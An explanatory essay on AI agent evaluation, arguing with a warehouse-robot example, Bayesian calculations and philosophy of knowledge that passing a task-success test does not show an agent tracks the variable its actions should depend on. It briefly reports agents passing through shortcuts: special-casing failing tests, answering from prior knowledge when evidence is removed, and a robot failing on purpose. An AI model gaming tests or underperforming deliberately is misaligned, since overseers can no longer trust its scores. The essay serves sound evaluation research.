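# Why passing a task-success test does not show that an agent tracks the variables its actions depend on

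## The question, with an example of three agents that pass the same test

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts in some environment to reach a goal, with limited human input. The usual evaluation is a task-success test, in which the evaluator sets a task, lets the agent run, and scores only whether it reached the required outcome. Most current agent benchmarks work this way, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Pass-or-fail scoring is attractive because it is simple, scales well and looks objective. Companies rely on the scores when they decide what to release, fund and deploy.

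But an agent can reach the required outcome in more than one way. It may follow the feature of the situation that determines which action is right, or it may follow something else that happens to lead to the same action in the test. It gets the same score either way. Psychologists and educational testers have long asked how much a score on an exam or intelligence test shows about how someone reached the answers, and the same question now matters to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent outside the test.

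### States, observations and policies

For example, a robot might have to fetch a crate from one of two storage bays. The state of its environment at any moment includes where the crate is, which lamps are on, and where the robot stands. The robot has no direct access to this state, only to observations, such as camera images, which may leave out part of the state or misrepresent it. The robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed and done so far.

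The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines as follows. There is a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. For each state and action, a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. For each state, an observation function gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe there. A reward function puts a number on each action in each state, and the process starts from a randomly drawn state and runs for a fixed number of steps. A policy π takes the history so far, which is an observation followed by any number of action-observation pairs, and returns a probability for each available action:

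π(z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, zₜ) → probabilities over actions

The policy's inputs don't include the state, so the crate's location can influence the robot only through its observations. The robot could use the sight of the crate, but anything else it can see that correlates with the crate's location would work nearly as well. What the policy learned in training may also determine the action before any useful observation comes in. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) makes this point about agents that analyse scientific data: the data affect the answer only through the agent's observations, and the model also draws on what it learned earlier, so a correct answer alone doesn't show how much the data contributed.

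The decisive variable is the feature of the situation that determines which action is right. For the robot, it is the bay that holds the crate. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses "decisive state" in a similar sense. An agent tracks the decisive variable if, roughly, its action changes appropriately when that variable changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the decisive variable in the test but need not elsewhere. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, someone who walks into the warehouse and switches the lamps by hand intervenes on the lamps.

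### The crate and the lamp

Suppose the test consists of 1,000 episodes, each a fresh attempt in which the robot can visit only one bay. The crate is in the left bay in 900 episodes and in the right bay in the other 100. A lamp lights up above one bay in each episode, and in 980 episodes that bay holds the crate. The evaluator passes any agent that brings back the crate at least 90% of the time. Three agents take the test, named T, P and F for tracking, proxy and fixed.

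| Agent | What it does | Episodes it fails | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Looks for the crate and goes to it | 50, in which it fails to find the crate | 95% |
| P | Goes to the lit lamp | 20, in which the lamp marks the wrong bay | 98% |
| F | Always goes left | 100, in which the crate is on the right | 90% |

All three agents pass. Agent P scores highest, even though it ignores the crate when choosing a bay. No agent cheated and the scoring is correct. P did return with the crate 980 times. It scores highest because, in this warehouse, the lamp is a more reliable guide to the crate's location than T's eyesight. Agent F doesn't use eyesight at all.

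A stricter pass mark would make things worse. At 96%, the evaluator would reject both T and F and pass only the agent that follows the lamp.

The example is artificial, but researchers have found similar cases in real benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterpart of agent F in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads stored records of agents' runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A policy that always answers "unsafe", without reading the records, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the comparison scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe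 records to some degree. The model that was best at recognizing safe records, o3-mini, labeled 97% of them correctly, but its F1 was only 0.012 higher than the constant policy's. These results are due to the choice of metric. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, gives the constant policy 0.5, the same as random guessing.

A test that requires an agent to find documents can easily include incidental cues to the right ones. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes deliberately building such cues into a benchmark of ledger documents, where files containing the needed evidence more often had short names, sat in shallow folders or appeared early in search results. Software wrapped around a model can use these patterns without identifying the evidence from the documents' contents.

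An agent can also pass a test this way when nobody has planted a shortcut. Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark in which an agent answers biological questions by analysing data from single cells. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% correctly with no data at all. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain cell type after the experimenters had deleted that gene from the dataset. The agent noted that the gene was missing, named it anyway as the only option left, and received full marks. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it. Accuracy fell from 95% to 41%, a large drop, though on a small set of questions. The model's prior knowledge of biology, helped by the chance to rule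 out the other options, plays the part of the lamp here.

### What an evaluator wants from a pass

A success rate describes how an agent did in the test episodes. Evaluators nearly always want to infer more than that, and how much more matters a great deal.

The most modest inference from a test score is that the agent will do about as well in further episodes of exactly the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that suffice for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent samples from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Under those conditions, all three robots' scores are good predictions. Next week, in the same warehouse with the same lamp, agent P will bring back the crate about 98% of the time, and an owner who is sure that nothing will change should buy P.

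This is the sound part of an objection that Kirgis and colleagues discuss under the motto "a win is a win." The objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still succeeded, and evaluators should not dictate the route. They reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is a sandbox for predicting what an agent will do in practice, including whether it would still succeed after a small change in its tools or surroundings. The reply seems right to the extent that surroundings do change, as they do when a warehouse is rewired.

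An evaluator usually wants to infer that the agent will succeed when conditions are different. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an inference as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement (M) and additional assumptions (A) together yield the inference (I). Applying a score to other benchmarks requires assuming robust performance across related problems and data, and the original score is not evidence of that. In the warehouse, the owner would have to assume either that the lamp will stay reliable or that the robot doesn't depend on it, and the 98% score doesn't support either assumption.

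Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's demonstration that the same observations can fit rival generalisations that disagree about the next case. A model's success on a legal benchmark may be described as "general legal reasoning" or as "answering legal questions when the text is supplied", and the two descriptions can agree on every scored item but differ on a real research request. Similarly, Agent P's results fit both "fetches the crate from wherever it is, with the odd mistake" and "goes to the lamp". Ten thousand more episodes under the same conditions would measure the success rate more precisely, but it would still fit both descriptions.

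An evaluator may also want to infer that the agent has a certain capacity, such as the capacity to locate crates. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that reliable success is not enough for this, because the success may be a coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who tries to sort Ming vases from forgeries and gets a wide range of cases right. But his method reliably sorts vases by their condition, and it works in his sample only because the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin had memorised every vase he would ever meet in some environment, one might credit him with an ability in that environment. The warehouse owner can say about the same of P.

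An agent can also have a capacity and still fail the test for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single pass or failure doesn't settle whether a capacity is present, and gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstood the wording of the question. With a slightly dirtier camera lens, agent T would score 89% and fail, but it would still be the only one of the three that bases its actions on the crate.

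Both inferences have the same gap, because very different systems can produce the same outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore treats success as one component of the evidence for a competence and calls for others. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) names the missing component "success provenance", meaning whether the information that the agent acquired about its target supported the result that earned the score. A benchmark can verify the result without checking whether that information supported it.

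### How much a pass is worth

The claim to defend is that passing a task-success test is still some evidence that an agent tracks the decisive variable. The strength of that evidence depends on how well agents that do not track the variable would do on the same test.

A robot that picks a bay at random succeeds in about half the episodes and fails the crate test, so a pass rules out random choice. It doesn't rule out P or F, and an evaluator who thinks training could easily have produced either of them learns very little from a pass about whether the robot tracks the crate. Now suppose the crate had been in each bay equally often and there had been no lamp. Always going left would succeed half the time, and there would be no light to follow, so a score of 95% would be hard to explain unless the robot had tracked the crate. The same score would be far stronger evidence than in the original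 test, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a tracker is to pass than a non-tracker.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives nearly the same condition in its study of models' internal workings. Success on a stand-in task can justify a stronger conclusion only when it rules out other internal mechanisms that would also solve the stand-in but fail at the real objective.

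To judge how strong a pass is as evidence of tracking, the evaluator has to think of the non-trackers that could also pass. Agent F is easy to think of, but Agent P occurs only to someone who has noticed the lamp and checked how often it is right. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that even rigorous evaluators can foresee every shortcut an agent will find over a long task. The judgement therefore rests partly on a guess about what else could have produced the pass, and the evaluator can't get that information from the score.

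One response is to keep the success test as a check on behaviour and add a structure-specific gate, which is a pass-or-fail check on one claimed dependence, such as memory of an earlier event or use of a sensor reading. For the robot, the gate might require that the crate was in the camera's view before the robot committed to a bay. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robots take measurements with laboratory apparatus, similarly requires every reading that the robot cites to come from an instrument it used in that episode, under the required conditions. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan tasks on a phone, defines success in its gated settings as completing the task and passing every applicable gate, so an agent can't make up for a failed gate by doing well elsewhere. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) also keeps its gates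 out of the averaged score and treats them as conditions that a result must meet before it can support the stronger claim. However, *MobilePA-Bench* states that its gates verify observable compliance, not whether the agent used what it retrieved. Agent P could satisfy the robot's gate by turning its camera to the crate and still drive to the lamp.

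## What it means for an agent to track a variable

Roughly, an agent tracks the decisive variable if its action changes appropriately when that variable changes, but "changes when" is ambiguous. It could mean that the action and the variable vary together in the test results, that changing the variable would change the action, or that changing the variable would change the action through something inside the agent. These claims differ in strength, but evaluators often use the same words for all three.

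### Correlation, dependence and internal states

The decisive variable V and the agent's action A correlate if knowing one helps to predict the other across the test episodes. Correlation is enough for someone who only wants to use the agent as an indicator of V. A clerk who sees the lamp-following robot turn right can infer that the crate is probably on the right, as long as nothing in the warehouse changes. But an agent can pass the test without even this correlation. The robot that always goes left passed although its action never varied, so its action can't have correlated with anything.

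A correlation doesn't show what would happen if one variable changed by itself. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and how bright the night is, so each helps predict the other, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

To find out whether the action depends on the variable, an evaluator has to intervene. The expression P(A | do(V = v)) stands for the probability of each action when someone sets V to the value v from outside. The action depends on V if, with everything that V doesn't influence held fixed,

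P(A | do(V = left)) ≠ P(A | do(V = right))

This condition is not enough for tracking, because a robot that always drove to the empty bay would also satisfy it. To track V, the agent must reliably take an action that is right for each value of V, even when the evaluator changes irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. "Reliably" allows for some mistakes, so a robot that misses the crate one time in 20 can still track it. The agent must meet this requirement before an evaluator can say that it will keep succeeding when the usual cues no longer accompany the variable.

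The strongest claim is that the dependence runs through an internal state S that carries the variable:

V → S → A

Here S changes when V changes, and A changes when S changes. If an experimenter set S to "right" while the crate was on the left, the robot would go right. An agent's output can depend on a variable even if the part the evaluator is studying has no such state. Suppose a language model fills in payment forms, and the software around it looks up each customer's account number and replaces whatever the model entered. If a customer's account number changes, the payment changes too. The whole system tracks the account number, but the model doesn't, so it would be wrong to say the model remembered it. A claim that a model remembered, saw or worked out something is true only if the model itself has such an internal state.

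Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) defines carrying information strictly. A signal carries the information that a condition holds only if, given what the receiver already knows, the condition has probability 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it. By this standard, a lamp that is right 98% of the time carries no information about the crate. One of Dretske's reasons for the strict standard is that errors accumulate along a chain. If each of two links is right 91% of the time, the chain may be right less than 90% of the time. Evaluators of real agents have to settle for a stated error rate, but errors can still accumulate along a chain in those agents.

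Dretske adds that the information a signal carries must be what produces its effect. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If you hear that pattern but would have believed that any knock was your friend's, you don't know who is at the door, even though the pattern carried that information. Likewise, an internal state may carry information about the crate's location but affect the robot's action only through some other property, such as how strongly it is active.

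Even when an agent behaves correctly, evidence about its internal organization can help an evaluator predict what it will do in conditions that nobody has tried. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw a similar distinction between competence, which is a matter of behaviour, and understanding, which is a matter of how a mind is organized. They note that some philosophers would rather talk only about competence, and an evaluator who could vary every condition that matters might reasonably agree. But observers usually see only a small sample of past performance, often in routine conditions, and Queloz and Beckmann point out that competence which looks stable there may prove fragile elsewhere.

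### Nozick's conditions, from belief to action

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a text abridged from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), used the word "tracks" for a relation between beliefs and facts. He wanted to know what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge, and proposed two conditions, where p is a statement and S is now a person:

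- Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe p.
- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe p.

Adherence requires more than a true belief, because S must also believe p in slightly different situations where p is true. Nozick imagines someone floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain and give him the true belief that he is in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe he was, so the belief is sensitive. But the operators could as easily have given him some other belief, so in a nearby situation he is in the tank and doesn't believe it. His belief fails adherence, and Nozick concludes that he doesn't know he is in the tank.

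For the robot, sensitivity means that if the crate were not in the left bay, the robot would not go left. Adherence means that if the crate were in the left bay, the robot would go left, even if the light were a little dimmer. The robot that always goes left satisfies adherence whenever the crate is on the left, but it isn't sensitive. A very cautious robot might be sensitive but lack adherence. If it moves only when its camera gives a perfectly clear picture, it never visits an empty bay, but it also fails to fetch the crate in many episodes.

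According to Harvard University's *Nozick’s Philosophical Explanations* (2019), a set of course notes, Nozick himself extended tracking to action, with the rightness of the action in place of the truth of the belief. He then ran into a problem with the word "right". If it means "permitted", adherence is too demanding. Someone who gives to one charity when two are equally acceptable might easily have given to the other, and that is no fault. If it means "mandatory", sensitivity is too demanding, because someone who has to give to a certain charity might still do so if it became optional. Nozick therefore used a different sense in each condition:

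- If the action were not permitted, the person would not do it.
- If the action were mandatory, the person would do it.

The same problem arises in any task with more than one right answer. If both bays hold a crate, the robot may go to either, and an evaluator who marks it down for switching between them has misread the definition. The robot fails only if it goes to an empty bay or doesn't go to the only full one.

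The notes also reconstruct a version of the theory that holds the person's motive fixed. The equivalent for an agent is to hold its method fixed. A robot that uses its camera by day and the lamp by night may track the crate with only one of these methods, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

Nozick thought it plausible that a person's actions can track what is right only through the person's knowledge of it. The Harvard notes object that knowledge may be only one of several ways. The objection seems correct for agents, which is a reason to define tracking by what an agent does when someone intervenes on the variable, and to treat any claim about the agent's internal state as separate.

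Intervention also removes an ambiguity in Nozick's wording. "If the crate were not in the left bay" does not specify how the crate came to be somewhere else. The night shift might have delivered it to the right bay and switched on the lamp there, and the lamp-following robot would then have gone to the correct bay. But if someone had moved the crate by hand and left the lamp alone, the robot would have gone to the wrong one. An evaluator specifies which case is meant by stating what to set and what to hold fixed.

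### Luck and competence

The lamp-following robot succeeded without tracking in almost every episode, so its success wasn't lucky in the sense of being improbable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has an account of luck that fits this case better. Greco sets out its three terms in *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's 2021 book of the same name. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, for example when a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. On this account, a success is lucky when the competence in question doesn't explain it, even if the agent had that competence and used it.

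A robot could reproduce the archer's case if it recognized the crate in the left bay and set off towards it, but a wheel fault swung it to the right and another fault swung it back. The lamp-follower, by contrast, succeeds through a competence at following lamps. Relative to a competence at locating crates, however, each of its successes is lucky. An evaluator therefore has to name the competence when judging whether a success was lucky.

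Sosa also describes a fielder who makes a superb catch under floodlights that could have gone out at any moment. He gives her full credit, because the lights stayed on and athletes may take good lighting for granted. She does less well if we apply adherence to the catch, because in a nearby situation the lights fail and she drops the ball. Sosa's verdict is suitable for explaining the catch she made, but an evaluator usually wants to predict the next one, which depends on how likely the lights are to fail.

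Sosa's own theory allows for this. Greco explains that a complete competence includes both the skill and an appropriate situation, as when a good driver is on a sound road in good weather. In an interview with Marshall (2016) in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa adds that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be very reliable but have an unimpressive competence. By the same reasoning, an agent that can fetch crates only where the lamps are correct has a narrow competence.

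### Reporting, storing and adapting

Apart from success, which a robot that tracks the crate can still miss by dropping it, several properties are easy to confuse with tracking.

A report is itself an action, and it can track a variable that the agent's other actions do not. The robot might correctly answer "left" because it has read the delivery note, but still steer by the lamp. A report can also differ from what the agent believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which deals with the problem of getting an AI system to say what it believes, distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they have no direct access to the beliefs of a system they can't interpret. They can reward true answers and hope this produces honest agents, but the true answer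 is not always the honest one.

An agent can also contain information about a variable without tracking it. In Dretske's example, you glance around a room with 28 people. Your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you didn't count, so you don't believe there are 28 and can't act on that information.

The hardest property to separate from tracking is adaptation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability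 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter reduces the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse switches to the left. Because it adapts, it counts as an agent under this definition.

But the mouse doesn't track the cheese. Nothing it observes before choosing depends on where the cheese is in that trial, so if the experimenter moved the cheese by hand in a single trial, the mouse would still choose the same direction. The robot that always goes left is in the same position. If most of the crates had been on the right, its training process might well have produced a robot that always goes right.

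A thermostat tracks the temperature of a room, because it turns on the heater when the room gets colder. But if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent, unless one includes its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooling device. They say much the same about a policy that a developer trains by reinforcement learning and then freezes, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

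Their formal framework separates the two kinds of experiment. An object-level intervention sets a variable in one episode, after learning is over. A mechanism intervention changes how variables depend on each other in every episode, so that the system can learn about the change and respond. Tracking concerns object-level interventions, and adaptation concerns mechanism interventions. The distinction can be less clear for a language model with fixed weights, because it may read in its instructions that the rules have changed and act accordingly. The rule is then another variable in its observations, and an evaluator can test whether the model tracks it.

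### Hard cases

Suppose the crate is always in the left bay. A robot that looks for it and a robot that always goes left will do the same thing in every episode. Dretske's definition implies that no signal can carry information about the crate's location, since the probability that it is on the left is already 1 without any signal. The claim that a robot tracks the crate's location means nothing unless the evaluator includes situations in which the crate is elsewhere, and an owner whose crates never move may not care about those situations.

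Some strategies work whatever the value of the variable. If the robot has time to visit both bays, it can go left, then right, and bring back the crate every time. The crate's location doesn't determine which plan is right, so it isn't a decisive variable for the choice of plan. In Nozick's terms, going left first is always permitted and never mandatory. Later steps may differ. If the robot skips the right bay after finding the crate in the left one, its second move does depend on where the crate was. Because a variable can be decisive at one step of a task and not at another, an evaluator has to say which action the claim is about.

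Removing cues one at a time can mislead an evaluator when the cues are redundant. Suppose a robot can see the crate and also hear a beeper attached to it. The robot still goes to the correct bay if the evaluator only covers the camera or only silences the beeper, so the evaluator may conclude that neither cue matters. But if the evaluator moves the crate, both cues move with it and the robot follows, so it tracks the crate. Now suppose the second cue is instead a lamp with no connection to the crate. While the two agree, either the sight of the crate or the lamp may be enough to send the robot to the correct bay. Nozick observes that a fact can cause a belief that a back-up cause would have produced without it, so causation doesn't guarantee sensitivity. The evaluator can settle which one the robot tracks by making the crate and the lamp disagree and observing where the robot goes.

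Finally, an agent can track a variable and act badly. Sosa points out in the interview with Marshall that a perfectly apt shot may be a murder. A robot that finds the crate in order to steal it tracks the crate's location as well as an honest robot does, so tracking is no evidence of good intentions. An agent can also fail on purpose. If each bay holds the crate half the time, a robot that always drives to the empty bay scores zero, far below chance. It tracks the crate's location perfectly relative to the task of avoiding the crate, but not relative to the task of fetching it, because its actions are wrong for that task. "Appropriate" in the definition always refers to some task, and the evaluator's task may not be the agent's.

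### Measurement or proxy

The robot with the camera doesn't respond to the crate directly either. Light bounces off the crate, the camera turns it into pixel values, and the robot acts on those. Nozick notes that we know facts through such intermediate links, and that the links can occur without the fact. A life-size photograph of a crate in the left bay could mislead the camera robot just as a wrong lamp misleads the lamp-follower. We therefore need to explain why the pixels count as a measurement of the crate's location and the lamp only as a proxy for it. Otherwise, one might as well say that every agent tracks only its own inputs.

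One answer is that the variable has to cause the cue. Suppose a pressure plate in each bay switches on the lamp above it. Moving the crate by hand then moves the light as well, and the lamp-following robot goes to the correct bay. It seems fair to say that the robot tracks the crate by means of the lamp, as a driver tracks the fuel level by means of the gauge. Now suppose instead that the warehouse schedule determines both where the crates go and which lamps are on. Moving a crate by hand does not change the lamps, so the robot goes to the wrong bay. Similarly, Dretske's thermometer carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be at the same temperature, because only its own room affects the reading.

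The causal answer also explains a well-known failure that Bell and Wang describe. Researchers found that a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so the model could use its position to predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token is a proxy because pneumonia doesn't affect where it is placed.

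But a cue can be an effect of the variable and still be a poor guide to it. For example, any heavy load on the pressure plate would light the lamp. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that a measurement exclusively measures a variable if that variable is its only cause among those in the model. This is a useful ideal, but a camera image also fails to meet it, because the image depends partly on the lighting.

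The causal answer has another gap. The crate, the light and the pixels all lie on one causal chain, and causation alone doesn't determine which of them the robot is tracking. Philosophers of mind call this the distality problem. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, introduces it with cells in a toad's midbrain that respond to worms. The cells respond equally to worm-shaped patterns on the toad's retina, so their responses alone don't settle whether they are about worms or about those patterns. Garson defends an answer that Dretske gave in 1986. If an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state, then that state is about the snake, which the sight and the sound have in common. One could reply that the state is about "this sight or that sound", but some animals can also learn new cues, such as a smell, so no fixed list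 of cues can specify what the state is about. Dretske accepted that there is no principled answer for an organism with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium with an internal magnet.

A robot might be able to locate a crate by its shape, its label or a colleague's message, and learn to use a new sign when an old one stops working. Such a robot is easier to describe as tracking the crate than as tracking any one of the signs. It is also likely to keep succeeding in more conditions, because it doesn't depend on a single sign.

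Whether an agent tracks a variable depends on the range of conditions over which the link between the variable and the cue holds. Dretske's example is a voltmeter. Its spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere, and any of these would make the reading wrong. If all such possibilities counted, no instrument would carry information. People who use a voltmeter treat these things as fixed, and Dretske calls them channel conditions. Nozick restricts the possibilities in a comparable way. In an example he takes from the literature, Henry sees a real barn and believes that it is a barn. If the district is full of papier-mâché copies, Henry doesn't know that it is a barn, because he might easily have been looking at a copy. If all the copies are in another country, he may well know, even though his eyes and the barn are the same in both cases.

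Requiring the link between cue and variable to hold across a range of conditions seems better than requiring the variable to cause the cue, and it keeps what was right about the causal requirement. If the range covers only days when everyone keeps to the schedule, a lamp that follows the schedule is an adequate guide to the crate's location. If the range also includes people moving crates by hand, the link can hold only if the crate's location affects the lamp. So once the range includes interventions on the variable, the range requirement amounts to requiring that the variable cause the cue.

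Someone has to choose the range, and Dretske admits that there is a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in the choice of channel conditions. Bell and Wang reviewed how machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" and similarly found that what counted as spurious depended on what the developer wanted. Very few of the papers they coded relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalize, differed from what a human would use, or caused harm.

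Yao and colleagues define a measurement's validity relative to its purpose. Let Z be the true variable, Ẑ the measurement, and g the calculation someone wants to do. The measurement is valid for that purpose if g(Ẑ) = g(Z), meaning that the calculation gives the same result with the measurement as with the true value. A thermometer with unevenly spaced, unlabelled marks can show which of two days was hotter, but not by how many degrees.

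The intended use determines which conditions matter, but an experiment can establish whether the agent acts correctly in them. Tracking is therefore not a matter of opinion, even though a vendor could always pick a use for which the cue its product relies on is good enough. A vendor that picks a narrow range of conditions has to state it, and the buyer can then check whether that range covers the buyer's own warehouse.

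The definition therefore needs a range of conditions, C. An agent tracks V over C, for a given task, if it reliably takes an action that is right for the value of V whenever someone sets V to any value in C, and if changes to irrelevant features within C don't alter this. C must include at least two values of V that call for different actions, since otherwise there is nothing to track. A cue counts as a measurement over a range of conditions if its link to the variable holds throughout that range, and as a proxy if the link can fail within it. If pressure plates in the bays control the lamps, the lamp-following robot tracks the crate as long as the plates and bulbs work and nothing else heavy is on the plates. The same robot running the same software doesn't track the crate in the warehouse where the schedule controls the lamps and people sometimes move crates by hand.

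## Why one score fits agents that track and agents that do not

Suppose the lamp is right in 98% of test episodes both in the warehouse with pressure plates and in the one with a schedule. The lamp-following robot then scores 98% in both, although it tracks the crate in only one of them, and the score doesn't show the owner which. The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. A success score depends only on what the agent does in the tested episodes.
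2. Two agents can do the same things in those episodes and different things in others.
3. Whether an agent tracks the decisive variable depends partly on what it would do in those other episodes.

If all three are true, an agent that tracks the variables and an agent that doesn't can get the same score. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means the data fit more than one hypothesis.

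### The premises

The first premise is true by construction, because the evaluator calculates the score from the outcomes of the tested episodes. It stays true if the evaluator also scores speed, cost and any other measurable feature of the outcome. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, point out that policies with different strategies can match on a whole list of such measures. In one of their examples, two coding agents have to fix a bug. One writes special cases for the failing inputs, the other repairs the algorithm, and both pass every test. In their terms, a metric M "does not identify" a property φ if there are two policies with the same M and different φ.

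The second premise holds because a test takes the agent through only some of the histories that its policy covers. It requires only that some pair of agents, one that tracks and one that doesn't, can get the same score, and it isn't hard to build one robot that finds crates and another that follows lamps. The same weights produce all of a real agent's actions, so its behaviour on the tested histories limits how it can behave on the others, but the premise doesn't need every combination to be possible.

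The third premise comes from the definition of tracking, which covers every value someone might give the variable within a stated range of conditions. It is also the premise an evaluator can do something about. If the test combined every value of the variable with every irrelevant detail in the range, and the agent took the right action each time, there would be no untested episodes in which an agent that tracks the variable and one that does not could act differently.

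### Reading the whole record

Zhang and Li prove that the argument still applies when the evaluator has a complete record of the run as well as the score. Let E be the data that an agent received, τ the record of what it did and observed, and a its answer. For any τ and a, two agents exist that both produce exactly τ and a on E but respond differently to some edit of E. An evaluator who has only τ, a and the answer key c* therefore can't determine whether the answer followed the data.

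The proof constructs two agents that take the same actions, make the same observations and give the same answer on E. They differ only when the data is edited to support another answer, c′, in which case one agent switches to c′ and the other keeps its original answer. Any scoring rule M(τ, a, c*) receives identical inputs from the two runs on E, so it gives both agents the same score, even though only one follows the data.

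This construction needs a run in which the agent observed something that the edit would change. If the record shows that a deterministic agent never opened the data file, the agent would have given the same answer whatever the file contained. A record can therefore rule out tracking in some cases, but it can't establish tracking, because an agent may read the file and then answer from memory.

*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* (2026) makes a related claim about agents that seem to solve complex tasks by combining simpler skills. The same success rate could come from an agent that has learned parts it can reuse in new combinations, or from one that has learned a brittle routine for each kind of task. It is also compatible with rival explanations of how the agent plans, retrieves information or represents the state of its environment. The paper proposes that anyone who claims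 an agent has reusable structure should report a diagnostic result alongside the behavioural one.

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when observations are enough to determine whether a policy has a property. The condition applies to a finite list of deterministic policies, each of which either has the property or lacks it. A set of observations identifies the property if and only if no policy with the property produces the same observations as a policy without it. If two such policies did, any method based on those observations would give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. Otherwise, the evaluator can look up which policies on the list fit the observations, and these will either all have the property or all lack it. The condition doesn't depend on sample size, so when one kind of observation doesn't identify a property, collecting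 more of that kind can't help and the evaluator needs another kind.

Luo and colleagues apply this to logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some facts. They wrote seven simple policies. One changes its answer exactly when an edit to the facts requires it, while the others follow rules such as keeping the old answer, changing it after any edit, or always choosing the same label. All seven produced the same observations on the unedited puzzles. The full design used 36 combinations of edits, labels and ways of giving the answer, and it distinguished all seven policies from one another. Two well-chosen combinations were enough to distinguish the ideal policy from the other six. Once an evaluator has a list of alternatives, distinguishing a tracker from them can therefore take few tests, though those tests might not rule out a policy missing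 from the list.

### Twenty perfect episodes

Probability gives a more practical version of the argument, since an evaluator rarely needs certainty. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be T, which looks for the crate, P, which goes to the lit lamp, or F, which always goes left. It succeeds in 20 episodes out of 20. Assume that the episodes are independent and that each agent's chance of success per episode is its rate in the original test. The chance of a perfect score is then the success rate multiplied by itself 20 times:

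- T: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358
- P: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668
- F: 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.122

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is T, given the perfect score, is T's share of the total. The equal priors of 1/3 cancel out:

P(T | 20 out of 20) = 0.358 / (0.358 + 0.668 + 0.122) ≈ 0.312

| Agent | Probability before the test | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Probability after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.312 |
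| P | 0.333 | 0.668 | 0.582 |
| F | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.106 |

The perfect score has made it slightly less likely that the robot tracks the crate. Each success raises the probability of whichever agent succeeds most often, which in this warehouse is the lamp-follower. A longer perfect run would lower the probability of T further, to about 0.04 after 100 successes in 100 episodes.

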